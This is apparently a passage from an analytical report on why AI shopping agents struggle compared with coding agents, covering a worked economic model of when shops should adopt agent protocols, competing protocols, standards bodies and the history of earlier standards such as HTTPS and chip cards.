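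Developers build private copies of websites for the same reason. An agent can learn from a copy how to find the return button and even how to handle a sign-in code, but not how to get a real shop's consent.

A mathematical proof also doesn't need another party's agreement to be valid, whereas the return of a purchase is complete only when the shop accepts it.

### The comparison with coding agents

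Coding agents run on the same kinds of models as shopping agents but complete much longer tasks. In December 2024, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino already described code generation as one of the most successful uses of language models. Some systems could run their own code and use the test results to correct their errors, although people still set the goals and decided what counted as success.

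Programmers had spent decades building tools that these agents could use without any changes.

| What programmers already had | What it does for a coding agent | Nearest equivalent for returning a jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | Accepts typed commands and replies in text | A machine interface, at the few shops that offer one |
| Package registry | Lets the agent find and download other people's code, usually without an account | A directory of shops' functions |
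| Automatic tests | Show within minutes whether a change works | The refund, days later |
| Version control | Records every change and can reverse it | The shop's returns policy |
| A copy of the project on the user's computer | Lets the agent work without asking anyone else | None, because the order is in the shop's database |

Version control, which most programmers do with a program called Git, also solves much of the permission problem. The agent can work on a separate branch of the code, and a person can review the changes before adding them to the main version. Rejecting a bad change takes the reviewer a few minutes, but if an agent orders the wrong jacket, somebody has to pay the postage to return it.

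The comparison shows that models can do long, useful work when their surroundings suit them. It doesn't show that the tools made the difference, because coding has other advantages. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code for models to learn from, along with records of what went wrong and how they fixed it. Nobody has published a comparable record of people returning items such as jackets. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues could collect 2,294 problems from real projects for the benchmark *SWE-bench* (2023) because each came with a human solution and tests to check it.

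AI companies also employ many programmers, who use coding agents every day and can fix what annoys them. And whoever owns the code usually wants the agent to work on it, so consent rarely comes up.

Those who expect better models to close the gap can cite coding as evidence for their side. Models learned to use tools such as Git that people had made for themselves, and browser agents are trying to do the same with web pages. But programmers had always written scripts to run these tools automatically, so the tools already worked as machine interfaces, which a shop's checkout page never had to do.

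A fairer comparison would keep the user and the model the same and change only the surroundings. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino's paper comes close with its example of Sam, an imaginary founder. An agent could write Sam's sales dashboard and test it on Sam's laptop, but to put it online, the agent would need accounts with several services. Opening an account takes far less skill than writing the software, yet the agent is more likely to get stuck at that step. The comparison is still imperfect, because the example is hypothetical and models have seen much more code than sign-up forms in training.

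### When a shop should adopt a protocol

Suppose a shop has a million visits a year. If it supports a new agent protocol, it gains $2 from each agent's visit but spends $50,000 a year on support. It should adopt the protocol once agents' share of visits exceeds:

50,000 ÷ (2 × 1,000,000) = 2.5%

At the 0.2% that Packer measured, the shop would gain $4,000 but still lose $46,000 overall. The assumed gain of $2 per visit is also generous, since most agents only look at products. If the gain were 20 cents per visit, the threshold would be 25%.

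The share of visits that come from agents also depends on what other shops do, because people will use agents more if they work in more places. Suppose agents make 0.2% of visits when no shop supports the protocol and 6.2% when all shops do, with a steady rise in between:

agents' share of visits = 0.2% + 6% × share of shops with the protocol

| Shops with the protocol | Agents' share of visits | Yearly result for each shop that supports it |
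|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.2% | −$46,000 |
| 20% | 1.4% | −$22,000 |
| 38% | 2.5% | About $0 |
| 60% | 3.8% | +$26,000 |
| All | 6.2% | +$74,000 |

Every shop would be better off if they all adopted the protocol, but the first to do so loses $46,000 a year. Shops that adopt it keep losing money, and have reason to drop it, unless adoption passes 38%, after which the remaining shops gain by joining.

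Operators have a similar reason to wait. Suppose an operator would spend $5 million a year to support the protocol and earn an extra 50 cents on each errand that used it. It would need 10 million such errands a year to break even. If its agents run 100 million errands a year, it should wait until a tenth of them go to shops with the protocol. Meanwhile, no agents use the protocol at shops that adopted it early.

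A large platform can end this stalemate. If one company hosts 40% of the shops and enables agent access for all of them at once, agents' share of visits rises to 2.6%, enough for the remaining shops to follow. The platform also spreads the cost. If it spends $10 million on 100,000 shops, or $100 each, a shop with only 50,000 visits a year breaks even when agents make 0.1% of them. Meta and Shopify enabled the Personal Agent Protocol for Muse's users and Shopify's merchants together.

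In this example, a platform with 30% of shops would not be enough, because agents' share would reach only 2.0%. The platform's merchants would probably keep the protocol, since it costs them little, but independent shops would still wait to adopt it.

Better models can help with the coordination problem. If agents become good enough at using ordinary pages to make up 2.5% of visits, the first shop can adopt the protocol without losing money. If models also wrote much of the software and cut the yearly cost to $5,000, the threshold would fall to 0.25%, close to agents' share of visits today.

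But better models also make the protocol less valuable. Suppose agents complete 50% of their orders through ordinary pages and 90% through the protocol, so the protocol saves 40 orders in every 100. If a new model completes 85% through ordinary pages, the protocol saves only five. The shop's gain per visit falls from $2 to 25 cents, and its threshold rises to 20%. The protocol might still make errands faster and cheaper, but much of that benefit would go to the operator.

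The calculation doesn't help with a shop that loses money on agents' visits. For that shop, more agents are a stronger reason to refuse.

### Competing and complementary protocols

Three lists from 2026 together include 18 different agent protocols and related projects. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists nine, three of which have the initials ACP. The comparison on poppy.md covers seven, and a table by the AAIF covers eight. The lists still leave out some protocols, such as WebMCP, and they include IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which effectively ended when IBM merged it into A2A in 2025.

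Many of the 18 do different jobs.

| Job | Protocols | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool, or hand a task to another agent | MCP, A2A | Complementary |
| Identify an agent | Web Bot Auth, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa's builds on Web Bot Auth |
| Prove what the user approved | AP2, Verifiable Intent | Designed to work together |
| Find services | Agentic Resource Discovery, AGNTCY | Overlapping |
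| Let a customer's agent use an account | Personal Agent Protocol, PACT | Competing |
| Connect agents to shops | UCP, Agentic Commerce Protocol | Overlapping |
| Pay for small digital services | x402, Machine Payments Protocol | Overlapping |

Companies are competing over how agents find services. Branscombe points out that whoever controls this can influence which services are easy to find. Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote the specification for Agentic Resource Discovery, which launched in summer 2026. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations are in a "land grab".

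Rival protocols make the adoption problem worse. Suppose three equally popular protocols do the same job. The shop's threshold then triples to 7.5%, whether it supports one and reaches a third of the agents or supports all three at $50,000 each.

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds that developers have largely settled on MCP for tools and A2A for communication between agents, but that there is no clear leader for identity and delegation. Web Bot Auth is the most downloaded identity project, but it doesn't cover delegation. The paper also shows that the most publicized protocols often aren't the ones developers use most. Edwards runs two identity companies and so has an interest in this gap, but the comparison uses public data on downloads and programming activity.

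Published documentation can be misleading too. Dey and Viradecha tested Agentverse, a platform for hosting agents, in early 2026. Its documentation listed about 204 functions, but only 29 fully worked with an ordinary access key, and another 15 needed further credentials or information. They expect that by 2030, MCP, A2A and Agentverse's own protocol will either converge or communicate through a gateway that translates between them. With a gateway, shops wouldn't have to support every protocol, but its owner could charge for access.

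Standardising less would also reduce the burden. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025) argues that agents can work together with careful extensions of the existing web and little new infrastructure. They would need ways to exchange messages, keep track of earlier work and find one another, as well as shared documents that describe interactions.

### What standards bodies can do

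None of the main standards bodies can order a shop to admit agents. The IETF writes technical rules for the internet, which companies adopt if they find them useful. Besides its work on Web Bot Auth, its AI Preferences group is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, for example in training. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that the group doesn't try to enforce those preferences or identify visitors. It also finds less duplication between the IETF and the W3C than one might expect.

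The IETF has moved slowly on communication between agents. An IETF draft (2025) surveyed existing protocols in May 2025 to prepare for possible standards work. In January 2026, the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) still focused on identifying which standards agents need. On July 23, participants met in Vienna to decide whether to form a working group.

The IETF (2026) minutes of that meeting show broad support for the idea but little agreement on its content. Participants agreed by 158 to 30 that the IETF was the right place for the work and supported a working group by 154 to 51, but they rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. Only 42 were willing to implement the protocols, compared with 137 who were willing to write or review drafts. The votes were not binding, and the discussion moved to a mailing list.

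The proposal included a new layer to manage sessions between agents. One participant, Maxwell Gerber, pointed out that the next version of MCP would remove its own sessions. Another, Santosh Pallagatti, asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their software on an IETF layer when they already handled sessions at scale. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until someone had shown that agents could safely pass complicated permissions along a chain.

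MCP's new version came out five days later. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes it as a break with the earlier standard, especially for services that run on many servers. A company that waits for a protocol to settle avoids redoing its work, but if every company waits, the protocol's developers learn little from real use.

The W3C sets many of the standards that browsers follow, so it is the natural place to standardize WebMCP. To become a full W3C standard, a proposal has to move from a community group to a working group, show that it works in practice and pass a review by members. Companies that join a working group also agree to license their essential patents without charge, which makes the standard safer for competitors to use.

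NIST can bring companies together and fund research, but its guidelines are voluntary (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). In October, its staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agents' identities and permissions. Such guidance could matter more if government agencies or large companies wrote it into their purchasing contracts.

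The Agentic AI Foundation is closest to the software that developers already use. It hosts MCP, and people from Shopify and OpenAI chair and co-chair its commerce working group, respectively. The foundation's *Stripe on Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that companies should compete on products and share the basic protocols, because otherwise everyone else must adapt to a few companies' private interfaces. The foundation considers it too early to name winners.

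### How long earlier standards took

Earlier technologies that needed many companies to act also took years to spread.

| Technology | Introduced | Later milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic | 1995 | Half of the pages loaded in Firefox, January 2017 | About 22 years |
| OAuth | 2007 | Twitter required it for outside apps, August 2010 | About 3 years |
| Chip cards in US shops | Mid-1990s | About 3.7 million shop locations accepted them, mid-2019 | More than 20 years |
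| MCP | November 2024 | More than 110 million software downloads a month, 2026 | Less than 2 years |

For years, a site that wanted HTTPS had to buy, install and renew a certificate. News sites also had to wait for their advertising suppliers to support encryption. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began offering free, automatic certificates to the public in December 2015. Google later put pressure on the remaining sites by labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" in its Chrome browser.

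Chip card payments required banks to issue new cards and shops to install new terminals. In October 2015, US card networks changed their rules so that losses from counterfeit cards generally fell on whichever side had not upgraded. The number of shop locations accepting chip cards grew from fewer than 400,000 just before the change to about 3.7 million within four years. Petrol stations had until 2021 because their pumps were expensive to replace.

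OAuth spread faster at Twitter because one company controlled access. Developers who wanted their apps to keep working had to switch.

MCP's figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because developers can use MCP without any shop's agreement and automated systems may download the same package many times. MCP has barely started if measured by the number of shops open to outside agents, but HTTPS was also rare on the web at the same age.

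The delay for agents is therefore not unusual so far. OpenAI released Operator less than two years ago, and Muse has been available for three months. However, all three older technologies in the table eventually succeeded. Standards that failed, such as UDDI, also started slowly, so a slow start doesn't show whether a standard will succeed.

In each successful case, a powerful company or group made adoption easier or refusal harder. The parties didn't have to negotiate a joint plan. This supports a weaker version of the view that many parties must agree first, in which a few large companies can get most of the others to go along. Shopify has done this for its merchants, but no company has comparable power over Amazon.

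### Observations that would decide the question

The most direct test would send successive models on the same errands at the same live sites, with and without the sites' permission. With permission, each site would accept the agent's signature and give it limited access to a test account. Without permission, the agent would arrive as an ordinary hosted agent does now. These invented completion rates show what each explanation predicts:

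| Model and access | If models are the constraint | If agreement is the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no permission | 40% | 40% |
| Older model, permission | 45% | 65% |
| Newer model, no permission | 80% | 45% |
| Newer model, permission | 85% | 90% |

The agents must not disguise themselves, or the test would partly measure how well they evade anti-bot systems. The researchers should run both models in the same weeks, because a site might change its defenses between separate runs. With 200 errands in each row, differences of around five percentage points could easily be due to chance. Adding a group of sites that permit agents and offer a machine interface would show how much the interface helps once a site has agreed.

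The answer will probably change as models improve, because blocks by websites will account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose anti-bot systems block an agent on 20 of 300 errands. If the agent completes 26% of the other 280, it fails 227 errands in total, and blocks account for about 9% of the failures. If a better model completes 85% of the 280, blocks account for about 32%. At 99%, they account for nearly 90%. Weak models could therefore have been the main cause of failure in 2024 but not a few years later, even if sites blocked the same errands throughout.

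Shopify's adoption of the Personal Agent Protocol allows an easier test. Researchers could measure how Muse's completion rates changed at Shopify merchants after the adoption, and compare that with the change at similar shops on other platforms over the same period. If the rates rose only at Shopify merchants while Muse used the same model, that would be good evidence that access was the constraint. If they rose equally everywhere after a model update, that would support the view that better models will close the gap. Meta's own records should be enough to make the comparison.

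If newer agents use the ordinary pages more often than older ones did at shops that offer both routes, even though the protocol works, the protocol will start to look like a stopgap.
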